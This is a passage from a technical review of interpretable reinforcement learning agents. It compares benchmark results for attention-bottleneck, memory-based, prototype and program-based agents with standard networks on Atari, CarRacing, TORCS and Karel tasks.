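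The agent shrinks the screen to 96 × 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels. For each patch, it computes a key and a query of four numbers each, then compares every query with every key. A softmax converts each query's comparisons into weights that sum to one across all 529 patches, including its own. A patch's importance is the total weight it receives. The agent keeps the ten most important patches and discards the rest.

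The controller that picks the actions receives only the positions of those ten patches, not their contents. It feeds these 20 numbers into an LSTM with 16 units. The whole agent has 3,667 weights, whereas the standard network in the comparison has 445,955.

Keeping the top ten is a yes-or-no choice, so gradient descent can't train it directly. Tang and colleagues instead used an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. Each generation, it draws 256 random sets of weights near its current best guess, plays several games with each set, and moves the guess towards the sets that scored well. It also tracks which weights tend to improve together, using a table with a row and a column for every weight. This table has about 13 million entries for this agent but would have nearly three trillion for DQN, so this training method depends on the agent being tiny.

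The agent was tested on two tasks, CarRacing and DoomTakeCover. CarRacing shows a car and a randomly generated track from above. Covering the whole track earns 1,000 points, each step subtracts 0.1 points, and an average of 900 over 100 races counts as solving the task. In DoomTakeCover, the agent dodges fireballs and earns a point for every step it survives. The pass mark is 750 points.

The agent averaged 914 on CarRacing, the score for covering the whole track in 860 steps. A standard convolutional network trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 865. An older agent by Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which first learns a compressed model of the game, scored 906. On DoomTakeCover, the attention agent averaged 1,125 and the compressed-model agent 1,092. Scores on that task vary so much from game to game that chance could easily produce a 33-point gap over 100 games.

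The agent therefore did not lose any score, but it needed a lot of training. Each generation on CarRacing takes 4,096 races (16 for each of 256 sets of weights), and the agent needed up to 1,000 generations, or about four million races, to reach the pass mark. The only comparison with a standard architecture covers one task and uses a public implementation of PPO. CarRacing is also an easy test of vision. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) describes it as visually simple and reports better results on it from a similar agent with 62% fewer weights.

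### Changing the scenery

Tang and colleagues expected an agent that ignores most of the screen to cope better when irrelevant parts change. To test this, they ran trained agents, without further training, on versions of CarRacing with different road and grass colours, black bars at the sides, or a red blob in the background.

| Agent | Original | New colours | Black bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
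| Attention, ten patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| Standard network with PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| Compressed-model agent | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

This is the best evidence in the three papers that the bottleneck improves performance. The attention agent lost at most 5% of its score, while the standard network lost about 40% with new colours and 30% with black bars. The standard network handled the red blob well, so the paper's claim that the baselines "fail" is exaggerated. On DoomTakeCover, higher walls, a new floor texture and floating text each cut the compressed-model agent's score by around three quarters, while the attention agent lost at most 17%.

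The agent failed under other changes. When Tang and colleagues drew a fake second lane beside the road, it drove on that lane instead. When they replaced the grass with an online video, the agent focused on patches showing a cat, and the car stopped. When they replaced the grass with random noise, its average score fell to −58.

They then trained new agents in the noisy version from the start. These agents selected only patches of noise, so they drove by avoiding it. Narrowing the bottleneck clearly lowered scores on this task, from 660 with twenty patches to 577 with ten and 452 with five. An agent that sees only positions cannot tell a patch of noise from a patch of road edge once it has selected both.

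Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their first set of changes suited attention-based methods, since none of them altered the objects that matter to the task. They also suspect that harder tasks will require more information than patch positions alone. The agents are robust, but only to changes that leave the selected patches in the right places.

### The cost of the sum itself

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, came closest to isolating the bottleneck's effect. They added attention to the 2015 DQN network in several ways and trained all versions with PPO on six Atari games. They trained five agents per version and game, then tested each agent on 8,192 further episodes.

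In the main design, the network multiplies each location's features by an attention weight but does not add the locations together, so all of them still reach the fully connected layer. This version had a higher mean score than the plain network on five of the six games and a slightly lower one on Beam Rider, which is why the paper says the attention maps do not come at the expense of performance.

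When Nikulin and colleagues summed the weighted features over the whole screen, scores fell on all six games, to below the plain network's. The summed version kept 83% of the unsummed version's score on Breakout but only 38% on Enduro and 20% on Space Invaders. The researchers suggest that the sum loses the positions of objects. But summing also cut the number of weights from about 1.8 million to 264,000, which may account for some of the drop.

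They also tested Sorokin and colleagues' soft attention without the LSTM. Its mean scores were lower than the plain network's on all six games, but the gap was large on Beam Rider (701 against 6,949) and small on Breakout (601 against 618). The 2015 collapse on Breakout therefore probably came from the LSTM or the short training rather than from soft attention.

The version whose attention maps did not lower reward isn't a bottleneck, because the next layer can amplify features that a low weight scaled down. A dark area on the map therefore does not mean that the agent ignored that part of the screen. The summed version gives a firmer guarantee about what reached the decision, but it lowered reward. Nikulin and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in that the network that produced their sharpest maps scored lower than the one with coarse maps.

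DeepMind's spatial basis was designed to restore the position information lost in the sum, and the attention agent's strong results on many single games suggest that it largely works. Nikulin and colleagues mention the spatial basis but did not test it. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Lovering, 2019) describes a rebuild of DeepMind's agent for a reproducibility challenge but reports no scores. A direct test would be to train DeepMind's agent with and without the sum at several network sizes, keeping the vision layers, the memory and the number of weights the same at each size.

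Without that test, the three papers and the Samsung experiments show only that an agent can play most Atari games at or above human level through a narrow bottleneck. The bottleneck therefore need not severely hurt performance on a single game, and on some games it may not hurt it at all. There is less reason to expect this on broader tasks, because the standard network did better in the one experiment where a single agent had to learn many games.

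## Benchmark results for memory-based and prototype agents

Memory-based and prototype agents change how a network turns its description of the situation into an action, whereas an attention bottleneck limits what the network takes from the screen. These agents replace a layer of weights that have no assigned meaning with a comparison between the current situation and stored ones. One design outscored a standard agent on all eight games tested, and others performed about as well as the standard agents they started from. But most of these designs copy an already trained agent, so their scores are weak evidence about whether an interpretable agent can learn a game by itself.

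### A memory built for fast learning

The idea of a table of stored situations came from work on getting agents to learn from less play, not on interpretability. DQN needs more than 200 hours of play to reach scores that a person reaches in two hours. In *Neural Episodic Control*, Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) attributed this partly to gradient descent, which changes the weights in such small steps that a successful move needs many updates before it affects behaviour. Their DeepMind agent, NEC, stores the outcome of each move and can use it as soon as a similar situation comes up.

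NEC has the same convolutional layers as DQN, which turn the screen into a key, a list of numbers that describes the situation. Each action has a separate memory of up to 500,000 earlier keys, each stored with an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking that action in that situation. To value an action, NEC finds the 50 nearest keys in that action's memory and averages their estimates, with weights proportional to 1/(d² + 0.001), where d is a key's distance from the current one. A key at distance 0.1 counts about 23 times as much as one at distance 0.5.

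After 10 million frames, NEC's median human-normalised score on 57 Atari games was 54.6%, against 15.7% for DQN. By 40 million frames NEC had reached 83.3%, but a DQN variant that replays its most informative moments more often had overtaken it with 89.0%.

Pritzel and colleagues did not aim for readability, and nobody could look through half a million keys for every action. Their design became relevant to readability when other researchers made the memory much smaller.

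### Twenty keys per action

*Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, by Annasamy and Sycara of Carnegie Mellon University, presents an agent called i-DQN (interpretable DQN) that has only 20 keys per action. Each key is paired with a value drawn at random between −25 and 25 before training, and every action uses the same 20 values. Training adjusts the keys and the layers that encode the screen, but not the values. A key with a value of 25 for "right" therefore comes to represent situations in which the agent predicts that moving right will earn 25.

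The convolutional layers and one fully connected layer turn the screen into a list h of 256 numbers, and each key k is a list of the same length. For every action, i-DQN calculates:

1. a score for each key, h · k, which is high when the situation resembles the key;
2. a weight for each key, w, by applying a softmax to the scores;
3. the Q-value, Q = Σ w v, which is the weighted average of the fixed values v.

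Suppose an agent has three keys per action, with values of −10, 5 and 20, and must choose between two actions.

| Value of the key | Score for "right" | Weight for "right" | Score for "left" | Weight for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.114 | 3 | 0.665 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.844 | 2 | 0.245 |

The Q-value of "right" is 0.042 × (−10) + 0.114 × 5 + 0.844 × 20, or about 17.0. The same calculation gives 7.3 for "left", so the agent moves right. A person reading the weights can tell that the situation mostly resembles ones in which moving right is worth about 20, but not how the situations are alike, because the agent compares lists of 256 numbers that ordinary network layers produced.

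A Q-value is an average of the fixed values, so it can never exceed 25. That limit is low for games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where a single pellet is worth 10 points and i-DQN trained on the full rewards. Unless Annasamy and Sycara rescaled those rewards, many situations were worth far more than the agent could represent, and its highest key covered roughly all values of 25 or more.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

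- The Bellman loss is the squared error in predicting Q-values that DQN also uses.
- The distributional loss applies the same idea to the weights themselves. It treats them as probabilities of different returns and penalises them for disagreeing with the weights at the next step, after adjusting for the reward and the discount.
- The reconstruction loss measures how well a second network can redraw the screen from h. Because keys and situations are lists of the same kind, this network can also turn a key into a picture.
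- The diversity loss is ‖AAᵀ − I‖², where each row of A holds the weights for one situation in a training batch and I is the identity matrix. It is small when each situation relies on one key and different situations rely on different keys.

The first two losses teach the agent to play, while the reconstruction loss mainly helps people interpret it. Annasamy and Sycara varied the weight of this loss, providing a rare direct measurement of how much interpretability reduces performance. At the usual weight of 0.05, i-DQN scored around 6,000 on Ms. Pac-Man. Raising the weight to 0.5 and 5 produced clearer pictures but lowered the score to 3,245 and 3,013, respectively. Even at the usual weight, the pictures gave limited insight because they were a poor guide to the agent's choices.

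### What the eight-game table can show

Annasamy and Sycara compared i-DQN with their own version of Double DQN, a refinement of DQN that corrects a bias in its value estimates. Both agents trained for 10 million frames. The table below also includes NEC's scores at 10 million frames, as reported by Pritzel and colleagues, and the final scores of two other agents that trained for up to 200 million frames.

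| Game | Double DQN, 10M | i-DQN, 10M | NEC, 10M | Double DQN, final | Distributional DQN, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,533 | 2,381 | 3,461 | 3,748 | 4,056 |
| Freeway | 22.5 | 28.8 | 13.5 | 33.3 | 33.6 |
| Frostbite | 754 | 3,968 | 2,747 | 1,683 | 3,938 |
| Gravitar | 280 | 517 | 1,257 | 412 | 681 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,251 | 6,132 | 4,143 | 2,711 | 3,769 |
| Q*bert | 10,227 | 19,138 | 7,419 | 15,089 | 16,956 |
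| Space Invaders | 563 | 979 | 1,016 | 2,526 | 6,869 |
| Venture | 71 | 985 | 0 | 98 | 1,107 |

At 10 million frames, i-DQN beat Double DQN on every game tested. With a twentieth of the training, it also beat Double DQN's final score on five games and Distributional DQN's on three. These are the best Atari results against standard agents by any interpretable memory-based or prototype agent, but several factors besides the interpretable memory could have produced them.

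One is exploration, which Double DQN did by making random moves. i-DQN added a small bonus to each Q-value, equal to 0.01 times the standard deviation of the values under its weights, which favours actions with uncertain outcomes. In the example above, the bonuses would be 0.07 for "right" and 0.08 for "left", enough to decide only between nearly tied actions. Researchers class seven of the eight games as hard to explore, so the method of exploring could matter a lot. Making the bonus ten times larger or smaller had no significant effect, which suggests that its exact size was unimportant. But the scores were recorded during training, so Double DQN's were also lowered by its random moves, which i-DQN didn't rely on.

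Another possible explanation is the distributional loss, which Double DQN lacks and which also improves ordinary agents. Distributional DQN, which has no readable memory, outscored Double DQN on all eight games. i-DQN scored 4,916 on Ms. Pac-Man when this loss had ten times the weight of the Bellman loss, and 4,054 when the weights were reversed.

Reward clipping may also have mattered. DQN and its relatives usually clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man counts no more than eating a pellet. NEC and i-DQN did not clip rewards. Pritzel and colleagues credit this for NEC's strong results on Ms. Pac-Man, Alien and Frostbite, which are all among i-DQN's eight games. NEC explored with random moves and had no distributional loss, but it beat the Double DQN baseline on five of the eight. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different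 code and measured scores differently, but it suggests that a memory lookup with unclipped rewards can learn some of these games quickly whether or not the memory is interpretable.

Annasamy and Sycara averaged the best result from each of three runs, which overstates typical play, and they said they had not attempted an exhaustive comparison. Training i-DQN took about twice as long as training Double DQN because of the extra losses, so Double DQN could have trained on about 20 million frames in the same computing time.

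"Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks" reported no i-DQN scores beyond 10 million frames. NEC had lost its early lead by 40 million, and i-DQN might have lost its own too, particularly because its Q-values were capped. A run to 200 million frames, with the same exploration, rewards and distributional loss for both agents, would have shown whether using twenty readable keys lowered scores in the long run.

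### ProtoX and its recorded moments

An i-DQN key is a list of numbers, and the image the second network generates from it is often blurry. Prototype agents avoid this problem by tying every stored item to a real moment of play. *ProtoX*, by Ragodos and three colleagues at the University of Iowa, explains a jump in Super Mario Bros. by showing earlier frames in which the agent jumped over a pipe or a hole.

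ProtoX learns to imitate an agent that is already trained, in this case a standard network trained with PPO. Ragodos and colleagues recorded 30,000 situations and the action the agent took in each, then trained ProtoX to predict the action from the situation. ProtoX never plays the game during training and doesn't need access to the agent's weights.

Its first part is an encoder, which turns a situation into a list of numbers. The encoder trains on groups of four situations: a starting one, a second from about the same time with the same action, a third from about the same time with a different action, and a fourth from much earlier or later. Training makes the lists for the first two more similar, the lists for the first and third less similar, and the lists for the third and fourth less similar. Situations that look alike and call for the same action end up with similar lists. After training,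 the encoder's weights stay fixed.

Visual similarity isn't enough to explain a policy, because an agent may jump for the same reason in two places that look quite different. ProtoX therefore has an isometry layer, a matrix A that transforms the encoder's output. Training adds a penalty of ‖AᵀA − I‖² when A departs from an isometry, which is a transformation that preserves all distances. The layer can bring the encodings of a green pipe and a hole in the ground somewhat closer together, since Mario has to jump over both, while keeping most of what the encoder learned about appearance.

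ProtoX then measures the distance d from the transformed situation to each prototype and converts it into a similarity, exp(−0.05d). A prototype at distance 10 has a similarity of 0.61, and one at distance 60 has a similarity of 0.05. Each action's evidence score is a weighted sum of all the similarities, and ProtoX predicts the action with the highest score. In one example, Mario stands in front of a pipe and "right and jump" has the highest score, 27.8.

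The prototypes can move freely during training, but every 25 passes through the data the program replaces each one with the encoding of the nearest recorded situation. Many prototypes end up with the same encoding, and the program merges these duplicates afterwards. On the first Mario level, merging reduced 350 prototypes to 17.

Ragodos and colleagues tested fidelity on 10,000 new situations per game. For comparison, they trained an ordinary image network, ResNet-18, to imitate the same agents. They also measured fidelity at moments when the agent switched to a new action, which they consider most in need of explanation.

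| Game | Prototypes | ProtoX | Ordinary network | ProtoX, at switches | Ordinary network, at switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 42 | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Super Mario, level 1-1 | 17 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Super Mario, level 8-3 | 12 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

The average loss was only three percentage points, but in some cases ProtoX made several times as many errors as the ordinary network. On Mario level 1-1, ProtoX disagreed with the agent in 7% of situations, compared with 1% for the ordinary network. At switches in Seaquest, the error rates were 13% and 1%. ProtoX still did far better than a decision tree, which matched the agent 45% of the time on Pong and 31% on Seaquest. All these figures come from a single training run.

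The tests also didn't measure how well ProtoX would play, because every test situation came from the original agent's own game and ProtoX never had to recover from its own mistakes. Ragodos and colleagues did not need it to play well, since their stated goal was to explain the original agent, which would remain in control.

### A wrapper around a trained agent

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, used prototypes to choose the agent's actions. They call their Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) "interpretable-by-design" and report that it performs no worse than opaque agents and that, in a user study, it helped people judge when to trust the agent.

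PW-Net also begins with a trained agent. The agent's last layer is usually linear, action = Wz + b, where z is the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce. PW-Net keeps those layers and discards the last one. A person then picks example situations for each action, such as a sharp bend for braking, and sets how strongly each example supports its action.

For each prototype p, a small linear layer transforms z for comparison with p. If d is the distance between the transformed z and p, the similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.25 gives a similarity of about 1.6, and a squared distance of 4 gives about 0.2. The action is the sum of the similarities, each multiplied by its hand-set weight. Only the linear layers need training, and they learn by imitating the original agent.

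In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) compared PW-Net on six tasks with the agents it wraps. They also tested a version that learns its prototypes during imitation and their new version, which selects them automatically beforehand.

| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Prototypes learned during imitation | Prototypes selected beforehand |
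|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | −10.2 | 220.9 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 131.0 | 218.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 197.9 | 312.1 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | not reported | −83.1 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | not reported | 75,113 |

PW-Net scored within about 1.5% of the original agent on every task except Pong, where it scored 1.4 points lower. The Car Racing and Pong comparisons are less direct than the others, because Vamshi and Yang took PW-Net's scores on those two games from Kenny and colleagues but re-measured the original agents themselves. Tang and colleagues' attention agent scored 914 on Car Racing, but the setups may differ, so the table's scores are useful only for comparing the wrappers with the agent inside them.

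Close agreement is expected because PW-Net replaces only the original agent's final linear layer. That layer was enough to get from z to the right action, so z already contained nearly everything relevant to the decision. PW-Net's scores therefore show that the last step of a trained agent can go through prototypes with little loss of performance, which is a much weaker result than learning to drive or play Pong with prototypes from the beginning.

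PW-Net is hard to classify. Vamshi and Yang describe it as post hoc, while its inventors call it interpretable by design, and each description fits part of it. Its prototypes determine the action, unlike those in ProtoX, where another network still chooses the action. But the similarities to the prototypes depend on z, and the layers that compute z are as opaque as before.

### Automating the choice of prototypes

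Picking prototypes by hand is practical for Car Racing, where people can easily recognise a bend. It is much harder for Humanoid Standup, where the agent receives a long list of physical measurements and controls 17 joints. Learning the prototypes along with the rest of the agent failed badly in Vamshi and Yang's tests, as the table shows.

Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco had already found a way around this in their 2023 paper, *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*. In their Shared-PW-Net, several actions can use the same prototype, and the network learns during training which prototypes go with which actions. The method first groups the situations in which the original agent strongly favoured each action, and uses the centres of the groups as the initial prototypes. Later in training, it repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest real situation.

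In Car Racing tests by Borzillo and colleagues, a simpler version with learned prototypes scored 112, Shared-PW-Net with six prototypes scored 219.4, and the original agent scored 218.4. Their method of initialising the prototypes helped most when the number of prototypes was poorly chosen, raising the score with four prototypes from 211.5 to 219.2. Most of the apparent loss in score from using learned prototypes disappeared once they changed how the network shared and initialised them. This fits Rudin's view that prototype networks are hard to train mainly because researchers have not yet worked out the right training techniques.

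On Pong, Shared-PW-Net scored 13.0 and the original agent scored 11.9, although the two chose the same action only 88% of the time. Evidently many of the differing moves did no harm, so an imitator can play well with only moderate fidelity. The small lead is weak evidence that Shared-PW-Net plays better, because 13.0 was the best of eight configurations, and the others scored between 11.8 and 13.0.

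Vamshi and Yang select the prototypes before training PW-Net. They run the original agent and train a small network to arrange its encoded situations so that those with the same action lie close together and neighbouring situations stay neighbours. For each action, the prototype is the real situation nearest to a learned central point. They then fix the prototypes and train PW-Net as usual. Selection takes two to seven hours on one graphics processor. The method matched or slightly beat the original agent on five tasks and beat it by about three points on Pong. Vamshi and Yang suggest that representative examples help the agent generalise, but they tested only one Pong agent.

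### Supplements to the standard agent

ProtoX, PW-Net and both of PW-Net's successors require a trained standard agent. An engineer who wants a prototype agent for Pong must first train something like DQN, with the usual number of frames and amount of computing time, and then do extra work. Even wide adoption of these methods would have added a readable layer to the standard architecture without displacing it, so their good scores don't make its survival more surprising.

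Borzillo and colleagues acknowledge that relying on an existing agent is a limitation and propose learning directly from the game as a next step. *This State Looks Like That*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, presents ProtoSAC, an agent that learns directly. It builds prototypes into Soft Actor-Critic, a common algorithm for tasks with continuous controls such as steering or motor force. Each prototype represents a group of similar situations and has its own bell-shaped distribution over actions. The agent mixes these distributions according to how closely the current situation resembles each prototype. ProtoSAC matched standard Soft Actor-Critic on eight control tasks, including balancing a pendulum and landing a lunar module.

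ProtoSAC is competitive with a standard network, at least on small control problems, but it appeared well after standard networks had become the default. Among earlier memory-based and prototype agents, only i-DQN learned Atari games from the screen without copying a trained agent, and its reported results stop at 10 million frames.

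## Benchmark results for symbolic and program-based agents, and what re-runs changed

The whole policy of a symbolic or program-based agent is a table, a set of rules or a short program, so these agents replace more of the standard architecture than prototype agents do. On their training tasks, most matched standard networks or scored somewhat lower. The main evidence in their favour was that they kept working when the task changed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) repeated several of these experiments in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and found that standard networks can often do the same.

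### Learning symbols from a simple game

*Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, by Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan of Imperial College London, tested the idea on a small game. The player is a plus sign that moves up, down, left or right. Touching a cross earns a point, touching a circle loses one, and the touched object disappears. The game's four versions place objects either on a fixed grid or at random positions, and use either circles alone or both circles and crosses.

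The agent works in three stages:

1. A small convolutional network finds the objects. Garnelo and colleagues trained it beforehand to compress and redraw 5,000 random images of the game. Wherever the network responds strongly, the agent records an object, and objects that produce similar responses get the same type.
2. A tracker matches objects from one frame to the next. It scores each possible match by combining closeness, 1/(1 + d) for a distance d, with how often one type turns into the other and how similar the two objects' surroundings are. It then records how nearby objects have moved relative to each other.
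3. The agent learns action values with the same kind of update as DQN, but stores them in tables, one for each pair of object types. It adds up the values from every table that applies and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a cross is above the player and a circle is to the player's right. The table for crosses gives "up" a value of 0.9 and "right" a value of 0.1, and the table for circles gives them 0 and −1. The totals are 0.9 for "up" and −0.9 for "right", so the player moves up, and a person can trace that choice to the two objects.

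The comparison with DQN used the two versions that contain both kinds of object. On the fixed grid, DQN learned to collect only crosses within a few hundred rounds of 100 steps, while about 70% of the objects the symbolic agent collected were crosses. With random positions, the symbolic agent again reached about 70%, but DQN stayed near chance (50%) for all 1,000 rounds. DQN also did no better than chance when both agents trained on the grid and then played with random positions.

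The symbolic agent clearly learned faster, but 1,000 rounds is only 100,000 steps, while the 2015 DQN agent trained on 50 million frames per Atari game. Garnelo and colleagues thought DQN might eventually learn the random version, though not from training on the grid alone. They described their object finder as suited to very simple images. It had to distinguish three shapes on a plain background, which is far easier than finding every object in an Atari game.

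### How neurally directed program search works

Verma and colleagues chose a harder task, driving in the racing simulator TORCS, but avoided the problem of vision. Their agents receive readings from 29 sensors, including engine speed and the car's position relative to the middle of the track, and they control steering and acceleration. Neurally directed program search then produces a driving program as follows:

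1. A person writes a sketch, which is a grammar that limits the programs the search can consider. The racing sketch allows if-then-else choices between PID controllers, a standard type of feedback controller.
2. A standard network learns to drive by reinforcement learning. This network is the neural oracle, which the search consults for the right action.
3. The oracle drives a lap while the algorithm stores the sensor readings. The algorithm then generates several programs that imitate the oracle on those readings, tries them on the track and keeps the one with the highest reward.
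4. The current program drives a lap. The algorithm adds the readings from that lap to its store, along with the action the oracle would have taken at each moment. This step is input augmentation.
5. The algorithm lists programs with a similar structure to the current one, starting with the shortest. It fits the numbers in each program by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try. The new program is the one with the smallest total difference from the oracle's actions, Σ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖, where e is the program, e_N is the oracle and h is a stored history of readings.
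6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the reward stops rising.

Input augmentation matters because a program makes mistakes that the oracle doesn't. A program that drifts towards a wall gets readings that never occurred on the oracle's lap, and it needs to learn how to recover.

When Verma and colleagues removed either the sketch or input augmentation from the method, the search found no program within twelve hours that could complete a lap of either training track. When they removed the oracle, it found a slow program for the easier track and none for the harder one.

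### Reading the acceleration program

A PID controller moves a reading towards a target. Its output is c₁P + c₂I + c₃D, where P is the current error (the target minus the reading), I is the sum of the last five errors, and D is the previous reading minus the current one. When the reading rises quickly, D is negative and reduces the output, which helps prevent overshooting.

The published acceleration program is equivalent to this:

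```
if TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - current RPM)
             + 0.01  * (sum of the last five values of target - RPM)
             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - current RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's position across the track, on a scale from −1 to 1, and RPM is the scaled engine speed. When the car is exactly in the middle and its engine speed has just risen from a steady 0.398 to 0.400, the three terms are 0.159, 0.002 and −0.098, so the program outputs 0.063, a gentle acceleration. If the car were slightly off centre, the target would be 0.40 and the output would be about −0.098.

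A reader can see from these few lines that the program uses only two of the 29 sensors and that nothing in it responds directly to an approaching bend. The car counts as centred only within a very narrow band, so the second target probably applies for most of a lap. Branches made little difference on the easier track, where laps took 61.56 seconds with them and 61.60 without, but they saved about six seconds on the harder track.

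The program is also short enough that its properties can be proved automatically. Verma and colleagues proved, for example, that when the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. They judged the neural driver, which had three layers of 600 units and some smaller layers, too large for the verification tools of the time.

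### Slower laps and safer cars

On the easier of the two training tracks, the programs' laps took 13% longer than the neural drivers' (1:01 against 0:54). On the harder track, Aalborg, they took 45% longer (2:38 against 1:49).

The programs did much better in unfamiliar conditions. They finished all four tracks they had not trained on, while the neural drivers crashed on every one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. Verma and colleagues also simulated faults in the engine-speed and track-position sensors. With a 50% chance of a blocked reading, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the neural driver drove 21 metres.

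One explanation is that a short program has to learn general driving rules because it has no room to memorise a track. Another is that the programs drove more slowly, so sharper bends on the new tracks were less dangerous. Verma and colleagues' experiment could not separate these explanations, because every program was slower than the neural driver it imitated.

### A more cautious reward

Rajabpour and colleagues tested the second explanation by training neural drivers to be more careful. Both experiments used the same type of reward:

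β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

Here V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the middle. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5. If the car points straight along the track with d = 0.5, the original reward is V − 0.5V = 0.5V, so driving faster still increases the reward. The cautious reward is 0.5V − 0.5V = 0, so extra speed adds no reward until the car moves closer to the middle.

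The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The figures for the program and the original neural driver come from Verma and colleagues' experiment. The last column includes only cautious drivers that had learned to complete their training track.

| Track | Program | Neural, original reward | Neural, cautious reward | Cautious drivers that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 learned it |
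| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 learned it |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

With the cautious reward, most neural drivers that learned their training track could also finish the new ones. Those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three tracks in their group, so they weren't avoiding crashes by driving more slowly than it did. Networks can therefore learn to drive in a way that transfers to new tracks, and their failure to do so in 2018 was partly due to the reward.

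The programs still had an advantage in reliability. All three program runs transferred, whereas 17 of the 30 cautious drivers on G-Track-1 and 11 of the 15 on Aalborg never learned to complete a lap of their own training track. Rajabpour and colleagues also chose their reward after earlier results had shown that fast drivers crash on new tracks, which an engineer facing unknown conditions would not have known. They conjecture that faster programs would also fail to transfer, but did not test this.

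### Bigger grids and tighter parking spaces

Differences in what the agents observed explain another apparent advantage of programs. In Karel, a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. An earlier experiment by Trivedi and colleagues compared networks with LEAPS, a method that learns to represent programs as lists of numbers, then searches those lists for a program that earns a high reward. The agents trained on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids and then moved to 100 × 100 grids.

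LEAPS programs can check only the robot's immediate surroundings, for example whether the cell in front is clear. In the original comparison, one network took the whole grid as input, and another took only the surroundings but used an LSTM. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simpler, fully connected network on the surroundings plus the robot's last action. The last action provides a little memory, which the robot needs because its surroundings can look the same whether it is going up or down a staircase.

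Each cell below gives the average return on the small grid, followed by the return on the large one. A return of 1 is a complete success.

| Agent | Stairs | Maze | TopOff | Four corners | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.00 |
| Convolutional network, whole grid | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.01 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 |
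| LSTM, surroundings only | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 0.63, 0.15 | 0.36, 0.37 | 0.32, 0.02 |
| Simple network, surroundings and last action | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The simple network matched or beat the programs on every task at both sizes. In a maze, an agent that sees only the neighbouring cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in mazes of any size. An agent that sees the whole grid can instead learn details of the small mazes that don't apply to larger ones.

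The parking results are mixed. The agent has to leave a space between two parked cars, and the test spaces are tighter than the training ones. The programmatic agent in this experiment is a state machine that switches between fixed actions such as "forward and left" when a condition becomes true. Two of 30 state machines solved all 100 starting positions in both training and testing. Six of 15 DQN agents solved all the training positions, but none solved all the test positions. Averaged over all runs, though, DQN solved 18% of the test positions and the state machines solved 16%. The state machines' success rate fell less between training and testing, but it was only 26% in training, compared with 86% for DQN.

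Rajabpour and colleagues argue that common benchmarks understate the value of programs because they test skills that simple networks can also learn. They want tasks that require structures networks struggle with, such as stacks and queues, and built a maze with few walls to follow as an example. A language model wrote and revised Python programs for the maze and arrived at breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The program solved mazes of 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 cells perfectly, while a recurrent network averaged 0.09 and 0.11.

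This example has a flaw similar to the one they found in earlier work. The winning program reads the complete wall map and the goal's position, although they describe a task in which the agent senses only neighbouring cells. The result also comes from a single run of the program search. It shows that a general algorithm can work at any scale, but not that programs do better than networks given the same information.

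### Decision trees copied from networks

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) turned trained networks into decision trees. Their method, VIPER, has the tree play the game while the network supplies the correct action for each situation. It gives more weight to situations where a mistake would badly hurt performance.

When VIPER trains its tree, it samples each situation s in proportion to a weight, V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the value of playing well minus the value of the worst available action. Suppose two situations in Pong are each worth 20.9. In the first, the ball is far away and the worst move is worth 20.8, so the weight is 0.1. In the second, the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst move might be worth only 19.9, so the weight is 1.0 and VIPER samples that situation ten times as often.

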